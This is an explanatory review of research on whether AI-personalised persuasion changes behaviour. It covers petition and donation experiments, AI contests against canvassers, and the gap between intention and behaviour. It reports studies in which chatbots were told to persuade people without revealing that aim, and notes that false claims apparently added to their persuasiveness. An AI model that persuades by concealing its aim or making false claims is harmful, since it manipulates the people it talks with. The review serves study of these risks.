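# AI-personalised persuasion: the evidence on whether it changes behaviour

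## What would show that AI persuasion changed someone's behaviour?

AI-personalised persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to fit a persuasive message to the person who receives it. Most current interest is in large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that are trained on text and can write messages and hold conversations. Charities, advertisers and political campaigns fitted their appeals to their audiences long before LLMs existed, but mostly to broad groups, because writing a separate letter to every voter or sending a canvasser to spend an hour with each one costs too much. With an LLM, a campaign can now send a million different letters or hold a million separate conversations for roughly the price of the computing.

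Burtell and Woodside suggested in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that a political campaign could replace its door-knocking volunteers with AI systems that have a personal connection to each voter, and that whoever ran such systems might shift the opinions of millions of people in a short time. Jacob Teeny, a marketing researcher at Northwestern University, speaks of the "industrialization of influence" in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026).

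Few dispute that AI-personalised persuasion is cheap, but its power is disputed. To support the idea that personal messages work best, Burtell and Woodside cited self-reported figures from customers, 76% of whom said impersonal recommendations frustrate them and 78% of whom said personalisation makes them more likely to buy again. Experiments are needed to show whether a personalised message gets anyone to sign, pay, get vaccinated or vote, and researchers differ considerably in what they count as "personalised" and what they count as behaviour.

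They also differ over "persuasion". El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use the word for any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist. They distinguish rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice because, for example, a fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session. A donation looks the same in the data whether rational persuasion or manipulation produced it, so researchers who count donations can tell whether the influence worked but have to read the conversations to learn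 what kind it was.

### What "personalised" can mean

Suppose a charity that runs food banks wants donations, and one of the people it might ask is Maria, a nurse with two children.

The charity could use *targeting*, which means choosing who receives which message. It has one standard letter about school meals and another about pensioners, and Maria gets the first because she is a parent. With *tailoring*, the charity gives an LLM what it knows about Maria and asks for a letter that fits her, perhaps one that opens with a night shift on a ward. *Conversational adaptation* needs no profile. A chatbot asks Maria what she thinks of food banks, she answers that charities waste money, and the chatbot's next reply deals with waste.

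These can fail or succeed independently. Targeting may raise the charity's income without changing anyone's behaviour, if it only finds people who would have given anyway. A chatbot with no profile of Maria still adapts to everything she types. If adding a profile doesn't make the chatbot more successful, fitting the message to her may still be useful, because the chatbot may already have done so during the conversation.

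*Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (2008) defines tailoring as any method of individualising a communication in the expectation of a larger effect, and lists three strategies. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) explains that personalisation signals that the message is meant for this reader, feedback gives readers information about themselves, and content matching addresses whatever governs the behaviour in that reader. A letter that mentions Maria's job uses personalisation. If she doesn't give because she distrusts charities, the letter may hold her attention without addressing that distrust. Yazan and colleagues suspect that such differences account for some of the conflicting results on AI personalisation, where one team gives the model a participant's age and sex and another gives it their stated preferences.

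The choice of comparison matters as much. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals in generic, personalised and falsely personalised versions, with the false ones written for someone unlike the reader. The falsely personalised appeals did worst in both studies, and the correctly personalised ones beat the generic ones in only one. A large gap between matched and mismatched messages can therefore result more from the harm of a bad match than from the benefit of a good one.

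Much of the research on AI persuasion involves no tailoring. The literature review in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used tailoring.

### A ladder of outcomes

A *behavioural outcome* is something researchers observe people do, rather than what people say they think when asked. Some behavioural outcomes are much more demanding than others.

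| Outcome | In the food bank example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Maria rates her support for food banks from 1 to 7 | Her stated opinion moved | Whether she would do anything about it |
| Intention | She says she will donate this month | She is ready to voice a plan | Whether she carries it out |
| Small act inside a paid study | She signs the charity's petition on a page the researchers put in front of her | She will act when acting is easy | Whether she would have read the appeal at all if nobody had paid her |
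| Choice with her own money at stake | She gives up part of her payment for the study | She accepts a cost | Whether she would give larger sums, away from the researchers |
| Behaviour in ordinary life | The appeal reaches her phone on a normal day and she donates | The appeal works against everything else that competes for her attention | Whether the change lasts |
| Lasting behaviour | She is still giving a year later | The change outlives the message | Whether the people who dropped out before the follow-up changed too |

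Some well-known studies did not measure behaviour. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, British participants each rated how persuasive they found ten adverts, which is a judgement about the advert rather than an attitude to the cause. The researchers defended the measure by saying that they cared about whether people endorsed ideas, for which clicks are a poor guide. They also cited a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated with attitudes or intentions at 0.41. That correlation accounts for about a sixth of the variation, and it does not link the ratings to behaviour. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that people who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion said they would pay $33 more for an iPhone after seeing an advert written for extraverts, but nobody had to buy one.

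Intermediate tests of behaviour change can differ in whose money is at stake. In one experiment in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), participants could give away part of their own bonus, whereas in the next they only decided where to send 25 pence of charity money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) combined several kinds of test in the same design. Its 10,101 participants stated a belief about public policy, finance or health, discussed it with a chatbot or read about it, and stated the belief again. They were then asked for a commitment in principle, followed by one that involved money.

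Nearly all of this work consists of *survey experiments*, randomised studies in which researchers give the message to people who are usually paid to take part. In a *field experiment*, people meet the message in ordinary life. *Strategies for Effective Public Health Communication in a Complex Information Environment* (Niederdeppe, Boyd and colleagues, 2024) compares survey experiments to medicine's efficacy trials, which test whether a treatment works under ideal conditions, and field experiments to effectiveness trials, which test whether it works under real ones. The paper adds that specialists still disagree about how well efficacy trials predict the results of effectiveness trials.

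The ladder ranks outcomes by how much they demand, but people do not necessarily move up it one step at a time. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality while it talked with people about giving to charity. Trust and empathy changed, but donations did not consistently follow. Behaviour can also change with little change in attitude, as when someone who has approved of food banks for years finally donates because somebody asked. Political scientists call this *mobilisation*, which means getting people to act on views they already hold. It is one possible reason why Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on petition signing.

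### How to read the numbers

In a hypothetical experiment, the food bank charity recruits 1,000 people and randomly assigns 500 of them to talk with a chatbot that argues for donating. The other 500 talk with the same chatbot about recycling. Afterwards, everyone can give away £1 of their payment. In the first group, 75 people (15%) do so, compared with 50 (10%) in the second.

Assigning people by lot is called *randomisation*, and it makes the comparison fair. If the charity had let people choose whether to discuss food banks, the keen ones would have volunteered, and they would have given more with or without a chatbot. The recycling chat is an *active control*, a similar experience without the persuasion. If the second group had just waited, the gap might reflect the good mood or sense of obligation that comes from several minutes of friendly attention. The meaning of an effect depends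 on which control is used. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read information cards that also favoured one side, so their effects measure what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading. This is a tougher test than comparing it with a chat about recycling.

If the share of people who donate rises from 10% to 15%, it has risen by 5 *percentage points* (pp), or by 50% of its starting value. Whoever writes the press release will probably use the 50% figure. When few people act to begin with, a small rise in percentage points can be a large percentage increase.

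Another 1,000 people would not produce exactly the same 5 points. The *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty, and for two percentages it is roughly

5 pp ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 500), or 5 ± 4.1 pp.

That gives an interval from 0.9 to 9.1 points. If the charity repeated the experiment many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With only 100 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from −4 to +14 points, and the charity could not rule out that its chatbot had no effect.

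Attitudes need a different unit because studies measure them on different scales, such as a 7-point scale or a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose support for food banks averages 50 out of 100 in the recycling group and 54 in the other group. The *standard deviation* (SD) measures how widely the answers spread. If the SD is 20, the effect is 4/20, or 0.2 SD, which can be compared with effects measured on other scales. No formula converts 0.2 SD of attitude into percentage points of donors.

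*Preregistration* means that researchers publicly file their plan before they collect the data, including which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyse them. If a team measures twenty outcomes and the chatbot affects none of them, the team should still expect about one to pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. Without a filed plan, readers cannot tell whether the result in a paper's title is such a chance result.

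To learn whether tailoring helps, the charity needs a third group of 500, who talk with a chatbot that has read their profiles. Suppose 16% of them donate. That is 6 points more than in the recycling group, but it would be a mistake to credit all 6 to tailoring, because it is only 1 point more than in the untailored chatbot group, with an interval from about −3.5 to +5.5. Narrowing that interval to 1 point either side would take about 10,000 people in each group. A small study that finds "no effect of personalisation" may well have been too small to detect one.

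### The Facebook adverts of 2017 and Cambridge Analytica

The best-known evidence from ordinary life is older than today's chatbots. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by their Likes. They used a database of millions of people's Likes and personality-test scores to find which Likes went with which traits. A Like for *Stargate*, for instance, went with introversion. In the first campaign, they wrote some adverts for a beauty retailer to suit extraverted women and others to suit introverted women, then showed both kinds to both audiences.

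Matched adverts reached 1.58 million women and led to 238 purchases, while mismatched adverts reached 1.55 million and led to 152. Matching therefore added about five purchases per 100,000 women reached, from about 10 to 15, which is reported in the paper's abstract as "up to 50% more purchases". It made no difference to clicks. In the second campaign, for a crossword app, people who saw a matched advert were 1.31 times as likely to install it, an effect that came mainly from the audience that scored low on openness to new experience.

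Neither of the first two campaigns included a neutral advert, so part of both results may come from mismatched adverts putting people off. The third included a roughly neutral one, a puzzle game's standard advert, which the researchers compared with an advert written for the game's rather introverted audience. Of the people reached, 0.32% installed the game with the standard advert and 0.37% with the tailored one. This comparison is the closest of the three to what an advertiser would want to know, and it showed the smallest relative gain.

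Dean Eckles and colleagues raised the more basic objection that Facebook's software decides which members of an audience see an advert, and favours those it predicts will respond. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, illustrate the problem with a landscaper who tests one advert about beautiful gardens and another about saving water. The platform splits users at random into two groups, but within each group it shows the advert to the people most likely to respond to it. The water advert therefore goes disproportionately to nature lovers, who might have liked this landscaper whatever the advert said. If the water advert does better, the landscaper cannot tell whether the wording or the audience was responsible.

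Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, compared the audiences in 181,890 such tests on Meta's platforms and found that 22% of the differences between audiences exceeded 0.2 SD. In 3,204 tests that instead held back the advert from a random control group, only 0.16% did. Several of these researchers work for Meta, and they describe the uneven delivery as intentional, since it lets advertisers see how each advert would perform in practice. That is reasonable for advertisers. However, Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, reviewed 133 published academic studies that used these companies' A/B tests and found that most were wrongly presented as randomised experiments.

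In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and her co-authors accepted that the software could distort studies of this kind but thought it unlikely to explain their own results. The crossed design gives those results some protection, because an advert that appealed to everyone, or an audience that bought more whichever advert it saw, would have raised sales in matched and mismatched conditions alike. But the design does not protect against software that found keener buyers in some of the four combinations of advert and audience than in others. With 390 purchases among 3.1 million people, a small number of keen buyers could have skewed the result.

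Within months the research had become part of a political scandal. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to it. Michal Kosinski, one of the 2017 researchers, who never worked for the firm, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that his team's research confirmed that psychological targeting works as a tool of mass persuasion, but that research concerned cosmetics and phone games. Matz and colleagues had themselves said it was uncertain whether a 2016 campaign had used psychological profiles to keep people from voting, as had been reported. The scandal was about how the firm got its data, which doesn't show whether the data helped to win votes. To find out whether the firm's adverts changed anyone's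 vote, somebody would have had to withhold them from a random share of voters and compare turnout or results afterwards.

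## Can a conversation with an AI get people to sign a petition or give to charity?

Researchers have tested whether chatbots can change what people do, a test nobody ran on Cambridge Analytica's adverts. In paid studies, conversations with chatbots increased both petition signing and small donations. It is less clear how much a campaign or charity could achieve with them outside such studies.

### Real petitions and real signatures

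The two experiments that let participants give away part of a bonus, or direct 25 pence of charity money, were mainly about petitions. The first ran in September 2025 with 8,000 participants in the UK, and the second in March 2026 with 9,950. About 3,200 people took part in both, so the 17,950 responses came from 14,779 people.

Each experiment used eight petitions, all from campaigning organisations, and six of them appeared in both experiments. For example, Compassion in World Farming had a petition against the suffering of mother pigs, Liberty had one against facial recognition, and Refugee Action had one for lifting the government's ban on work for people seeking asylum.

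Suppose Maria, the nurse from the food bank example, takes part and draws the petition about pigs. She answers some questions about herself and rates her support for the petition and for the organisation from 1 to 7. She then has a text conversation of two to ten turns with a leading model, such as GPT-4.1, Grok 4 or a version of Claude or Gemini. The researchers have instructed the model to persuade her to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth of participants are in a control group and chat about a neutral topic instead, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

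Afterwards, Maria rates the petition and the organisation again, and a window opens where she can sign by entering her name and email address. These go to the petition's website, and the researchers keep no copy. If she signs, a real campaign gains a signature, although the researchers presumably can't check later that the name was hers.

The first experiment gave participants three more ways to act. They could give the organisation any part of a bonus. They could do a dull clicking task that earned the organisation 3 pence per click, up to £3. They could also redirect the money raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. In the second experiment, participants chose only whether 25 pence went to the organisation, GiveWell or neither.

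| What people could do | Effect of the persuasive chat, first experiment | Effect, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Give away part of their own bonus | About £0.08 more per person | Not measured |
| Click to earn money for the organisation | 2.3 more clicks per person | Not measured |
| Choose where charity money goes | 11.3 pp shift towards the organisation | 6.1 pp shift towards the organisation |

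The campaigns gained about one extra signature for every eight persuasive conversations in the first experiment, and one for every five in the second. These figures are fairly precise because the samples were large. The second experiment had about 2,000 people in the neutral chat and 8,000 in the persuasive ones, so the 95% confidence interval extends at most about 2.5 percentage points either side of the 19.7-point increase, however many people would have signed anyway. For the first experiment, the limit is about 2.7 points.

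The rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the experiments differed in too many ways to show what caused it. For the second, the researchers used newer versions of some models and replaced petitions about nuclear war and the banks' role in the climate crisis with others about disabled children and economic inequality. They also changed the instructions: many of the models in the first experiment had to rely on facts about the petition or the organisation, while those in the second followed one of eight strategies for getting people to act. The eight strategies won similar numbers of signatures.

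People's behaviour changed much less when their own money was involved. Bonuses in the first experiment were £0.50, £1, £2 or £4. If the four amounts were equally common, the average bonus was about £1.88, and the extra 8 pence was roughly 4% of that. The 2.3 extra clicks were worth 7 pence to the organisation, but that result deserves little weight because it loses statistical significance if a single petition is left out.

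All the models in the persuasive chats had the same basic instruction, which was to get a signature. The people who donated had just heard why they should sign something, so the small sums they gave don't show how well a chatbot would do if it asked for money.

The neutral chat controls for the effect of friendly attention, but it does not separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of being asked. One group had just talked with a chatbot that was trying to get them to sign, while the other had chatted about recycling before reaching the same window. Neither experiment included a leaflet or a volunteer, which might have won as many signatures.

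Some participants may also have signed because they guessed what the researchers hoped for. Hiding the chatbot's aim should have made this harder to guess, but someone who sees a petition about pigs after discussing pigs for several minutes can probably work it out. The concealment also makes the results harder to apply to real campaigns. People who open a chat on a campaign's website know that the campaign wants something from them, so they may be more guarded than the participants were.

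Participants earned about £12 an hour, and the conversation was part of the job. The researchers said this degree of captive attention may not exist elsewhere. Fewer than one in twenty dropped out after being assigned to a conversation. On a campaign's own website, where nobody is paid to stay, many more would presumably leave before the chatbot had made its case.

### The chatbot against professional fundraisers

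In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the same five researchers and three others then compared AI systems with people in a series of contests, the last of which was about money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm, and chose Save the Children because the firm's team knew it well, having raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and the four best won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

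Their opponent was Claude Opus 4.6, which had done best in the earlier contests. The researchers told it to use concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The persuasive conversations typically lasted ten minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children and how much to keep.

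In the version of the paper revised in November 2026, people who had talked with the AI gave an average of 21.3 percentage points more of their £1 bonus than people who had had the neutral chat, or about 21 pence more. People who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 percentage points more, or about 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. This ratio is less stable than the difference between the two effects, because it divides by the canvassers' effect, which is small and uncertain. An earlier version of the paper reported effects of 17.2 pp for the AI and 6.4 pp for the canvassers, with a 95% confidence interval for the canvassers of 0.0 to 12.8 pp. If the canvassers' true effect were near the bottom of that range, the AI would be dozens of times as effective, and if it were near the top, less than one and a half times.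 The difference was much better established. It was 10.8 pp in the earlier version, with an interval of 6.4 to 15.1, and is 14.7 pp using the revised effects.

The earlier version also reported that the share of people who gave anything was 6.0 pp higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and that donors gave 12.9 pp more of their bonus on average. Much of the AI's lead therefore seems to have come from larger gifts, although the donors in the two groups may have been different kinds of people.

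Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all fourteen questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them. Some of these questions were about tactics the researchers had not told the AI to use, such as helping people form a definite plan or getting them to commit step by step. The AI may have used a wider range of techniques than the canvassers, or people who enjoyed the conversation may have rated the AI highly on everything.

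### How much did typing handicap the canvassers?

Canvassers normally work face to face, where they can hear hesitation and see when someone is about to walk away, but in the contest they had only text. They had a week's notice, but the researchers gave them no live practice in the format, whereas the debaters in an earlier contest had about an hour and a half.

In that earlier part of the series, a contest about policies such as raising the state pension age, 19 professional canvassers shifted people's opinions by 6.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The best amateurs from an online persuasion tournament did about as well (7.2 points), and elite competitive debaters did better (8.3 points). The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers but had no visible edge over talented amateurs, so they probably lost a good part of their skill when they had to type.

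Typing is also slow. The debaters took around 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no better at changing opinions than debaters they had coached for about eight hours. They did not repeat this test with donations, so nobody knows whether an AI under these limits would still have raised more money than the canvassers. But a canvasser at a front door can say in a minute what would take several minutes to type, so the contest may well exaggerate the AI's lead over canvassers doing their usual work.

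The canvassers might have seemed warmer in person. Over text, participants found the AI more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to, so the canvassers had no advantage in warmth for the AI's facts to outweigh. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, but that research was about political messages. Asking for money in person adds a pressure that has little to do with the quality of the message, and most people find it easier to refuse a request in a chat window than face to face.

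### Would it work with larger sums?

Linch (2026) argued in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, that the donation study substantially overstates its result. Linch's reasoning was that the canvassers were competing for fractions of a pound, and what works for such sums may not work for the decisions donors normally make.

The canvassers' record supports this. They had raised an average of about £36 per donor for Save the Children, so they were used to asking for tens of pounds. A £1 bonus is too small to show that skill. A canvasser who persuaded one person in twenty to give £40, and got nothing from the rest, would average £2 per conversation at the door. In the experiment, that one person could give at most £1, so the average would fall to 5 pence and the canvasser would look much worse than a chatbot that got 21 pence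 from everyone.

The cap could also have hidden some of the AI's success, since someone the AI persuaded to give £20 would have counted as giving £1. The small stakes do not explain why the AI did better, because the canvassers were asking the same sort of people for the same small amounts. Linch's objection is therefore a good reason not to assume that AI would triple a charity's income, but a weaker reason to doubt that the AI was better at the task in the experiment. Linch accepts that AI systems beat experts in settings like this one. For persuasion in general, Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world so far, and places current systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional.

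Another difficulty is that participants gave from money the researchers had just handed them, and people may part with a windfall more easily than with their wages. If the windfall made everyone more generous by the same amount, giving would also rise after the neutral chat, and the difference between the groups would stay the same. The result would be misleading only if people were also easier to persuade to give away a windfall than money they had earned. That is plausible, and neither the petition experiments nor the contest with the canvassers tested it.

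*Donations in the digital age*, a trial that researchers at the University of Bern have registered, may help answer the question that Linch raises. It studies how people's reactions to machines affect what they donate, and its participants do a task that takes real effort before they decide about money. The trial is due to end in February 2027. The sums will probably be small, as they are in most online experiments, so settling the question would require a study of a charity's own donors giving from their own bank accounts.

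### The price of ten minutes' attention

The participants in the donation contest also earned about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of a participant's time cost the researchers £2. In that time, the AI raised an extra 21 pence for Save the Children. A charity that paid people the same rate to listen would lose about £1.80 on every conversation, before paying for the AI. The researchers could disregard this loss because they were studying how persuasive the AI was once someone was listening. They also removed people who failed a check on whether they were engaging properly, so the participants were more attentive than the public is likely to be.

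In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that the latest models can be better than experienced campaigners at getting people to give money, at least in an experiment. He thinks being persuasive is easy but getting someone's attention is difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues say much the same about their own work, and note that long text conversations are hard to reproduce when nobody pays people to take part.

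A charity gets some people's attention without paying for it, when they visit its website, reply to its text messages or ring with questions. A chatbot could talk with any of them. But these people have already shown an interest, and some would have given without a conversation. To learn how much the chatbot increased donations, the charity would have to switch it off for a random share of them and compare what the two groups gave.

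### No profile of the donor

Neither the petition experiments nor the donation contest used tailoring. The AI started without a profile of the person, so it could adapt only to what they said during the conversation, which the canvassers could do too.

The effects can therefore be attributed only to the AI conversation as a whole. A chatbot without personal data can get more signatures and more pennies in donations than a neutral chat does, but the results don't show how much of this depends on adapting to each reply. Testing that would have required another group whose chatbot made the same case in the same order whatever people typed. The results also don't show what giving the chatbot a profile of each person would have added. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* comes closer to that question by comparing donation appeals at several levels of personalisation.

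In YouGov's UK survey *Bots for good?*, 59% of people opposed donation appeals that AI had personalised using a donor's past gifts, and only 14% found them acceptable, according to Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026). Fewer people, 45%, opposed chatbots that help charities answer enquiries from the public. The AI that raised money for Save the Children had no information about anyone's past gifts, so a charity could copy it without using the kind of personalisation that most people in the survey opposed. A charity would find it harder to copy the experiment's other condition, in which people did not know whether they were talking to a machine.

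## Does changing people's minds change what they do?

In the petition experiments, the chatbots made people more supportive of the petitions and more likely to sign them. People may have signed because a chatbot had changed their minds, and whatever changes minds best may also win the most signatures. Much of the research on AI persuasion depends on these assumptions. A typical study compares two approaches, such as a conversation and a static message, and reports which shifted attitudes further. Such comparisons are a poor guide to behaviour if the approach that shifts attitudes further isn't also the one that gets more people to act.

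Pooling the studies does not solve this problem. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* had to combine measures as different as policy support, intentions, compliance with a request and ratings of how effective a message seemed. It took from each study the measure closest to a real change in belief or behaviour, and used ratings of the message only where a study had nothing better.

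### From intention to action

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviewed 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intention to do something and researchers had then measured whether they did it. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 SD and behaviour by 0.36 SD, so behaviour changed a little over half as much as intentions did. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because the review included only experiments that had clearly changed intentions, which favours studies that overestimated the change by chance.

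Psychologists call the shortfall the *intention-behaviour gap*. Some vaccination messages, for example, raised intentions but had no effect on vaccinations. Conversely, Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, describe 15 further experiments from the 2006 review that barely changed intentions (0.07 SD) but changed behaviour by 0.20 SD, presumably by some other route, such as making people more confident that they could act.

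The gap varies with the behaviour. In a review of 11 experiments on physical activity, also described by Conner and Norman, intentions rose by 0.45 SD and activity by only 0.15 SD. Intentions carry over better when people have control over the behaviour, when habit doesn't govern it, and when researchers measure the behaviour within about three months. They should therefore carry over better to an easy, one-off act such as signing a petition minutes after a conversation.

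If effects on behaviour were always the same fraction of effects on intentions, such as half, a charity could still pick the right chatbot by comparing effects on intentions. The older evidence is fairly encouraging, because treatments that changed intentions more usually changed behaviour more. The correlation between the two effects was 0.57 across the experiments in the 2006 review and 0.50 across the physical activity experiments.

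### The correlation in the petition experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern among their chatbots. Their first experiment had 15 persuasive conditions, combining each of five models with three kinds of instruction: use facts about the petition, use facts about the organisation, or follow a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200. For each condition, they calculated how much the chatbot raised support for the petition and how much it raised signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05; it would have been close to 1 if the conditions that raised support most had also raised signing most. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

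Participants also rated how much they had learned from the conversation, from 0 to 100. The conditions in which people felt they had learned a lot raised support most, but people in those conditions were no more likely to sign than people in the others.

| Correlation across conditions | First experiment (15 conditions) | Second experiment (8 conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support with effect on signing | 0.05 (−0.47 to 0.55) | 0.18 (−0.60 to 0.79) |
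| Learning with effect on support | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.96) | 0.85 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Learning with effect on signing | −0.15 (−0.62 to 0.39) | −0.16 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published correlations. They are wide because what counts here is the number of conditions, and the thousands of participants do not add to it. The usual method converts the correlation *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts back:

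tanh(arctanh *r* ± 1.96 / √(*n* − 3))

With *r* = 0.05 and *n* = 15, arctanh *r* is 0.05 and the margin is 1.96/√12, or 0.57. The interval is therefore −0.52 to 0.62, which converts back to −0.47 to 0.55 for *r*. With *r* = 0.18 and *n* = 8, the margin is 1.96/√5, or 0.88, and the interval for *r* is −0.60 to 0.79.

So the experiments do not rule out a correlation of 0.5, about what the older research found for intentions. Even if we assume that both experiments estimate the same underlying correlation and pool their results, the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.51. Hackenburg and colleagues mostly write that they found no evidence of a correlation, which is right, but in one heading they write that the two kinds of change "are uncorrelated", and 23 conditions are too few to show that. To estimate a correlation near zero to within 0.2 either way, they would have needed about 97 conditions.

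The eight strategies also differed little in their effects on signing, which ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, while their effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 SD. Each condition in the first experiment had around 430 people, so chance alone could move its share of signers by up to 4.7 points either way. If the true effects on signing differed by two or three points, the measured differences would be mostly noise, and even a perfect correlation between effects on support and effects on signing would look weak.

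Noise is a weaker explanation for the second experiment's result, because each strategy had about 1,000 people. The test statistic for differences between the strategies was 22.4, and chance alone would produce about 7 on average. Roughly a third of the measured variation in signing between strategies was therefore noise, which could make a true correlation of 0.6 look like 0.5 but would not eliminate it.

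The results on learning are better evidence of a difference between support and signing. In the first experiment, the interval for the link between learning and support (0.65 to 0.96) lies entirely above the interval for learning and signing (−0.62 to 0.39). In the second, the two intervals overlap. Some of the strong link with support may come from how people fill in questionnaires, since a satisfying conversation could raise both their rating of what they had learned and their rating of the petition, but this is less likely to affect whether they sign.

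### Evidence that points the other way

O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, reviewed 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The relative effectiveness of the messages was "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this review among research showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always correspond, though its main finding is that they usually do.

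Both results could be right, because the measures differ. O'Keefe found intentions an especially good guide to behaviour, whereas the petition experiments compared signing with support for the petition, which is less directly tied to the act. Conner and Norman note that psychologists who want to predict behaviour usually ask about people's attitude to the behaviour itself. Someone can favour better lives for pigs and still think that online petitions achieve nothing. People's answers about whether signing is worthwhile might have predicted signatures better than their answers about pigs did.

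In experiments, Akbulut and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro with one-sided information cards. On public policy, the chatbot was better than the cards at changing beliefs and at getting people to say they would sign a petition, but not detectably better at getting them to give up part of a bonus. On health, it changed some people's preferences but did not detectably change what they did.

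The petition result is weaker evidence of a link between belief and behaviour than it looks. Participants saw a petition that matched the belief they had just stated, and the researchers counted a signature only if the petition also supported the side the chatbot had argued for. People who ended up on the other side could not add to the count, so belief and signing were bound to be correlated to some extent.

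Akbulut and colleagues also report that participants in India made more commitments on policy and health than those in Britain and America, although their existing beliefs strengthened less. This comparison pools people who talked with the chatbot and people who read the cards. The difference may arise because the Indian participants were more willing to agree to requests of any kind, whether or not an AI was involved.

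Hackenburg and colleagues advise researchers who care about behaviour to measure it. That advice holds even if changes in attitudes and behaviour are correlated, because nobody knows how strongly. A study that finds one chatbot better than another at changing attitudes may be a good guide to behaviour or a useless one, and the evidence on AI conversations is too thin to tell which.

### Facts change minds

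Researchers know much more about what makes a chatbot good at changing attitudes than about what makes it good at changing behaviour. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) randomly assigned different instructions to chatbots, counted the factual claims each instruction produced, and compared the counts with people's attitudes after the conversation. Instructions that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive.

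The contests between AI and human persuaders extended this to people. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims that a fact-checker could test in conversations from 13 conditions, whose persuaders included ordinary members of the public, debating champions and several AI models. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between conditions in how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims apparently helped to persuade people too.

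The persuaders differed in many other ways, so a better test is the condition in which the AI had to write at the debaters' speed and length. The researchers could easily control speed, but the models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers reset the target length every day. For example, if the target was 51 words and the AI had averaged 60 by the halfway point, the target for the second half became 42, which would bring the overall average to 51. By the end, the AI had averaged 55 words.

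The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI, and shifted opinions by 4.2 points less on a 100-point scale. The difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. People's ratings of how much they learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat or felt understood.

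This fits the idea that AI persuades by supplying more information, but the restrictions changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Coaching had raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they went from about three per conversation to between four and five. The restricted AI therefore made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but persuaded people no better, which doesn't fit the idea. Either the debaters chose their claims well or they had some other strength that the count doesn't measure.

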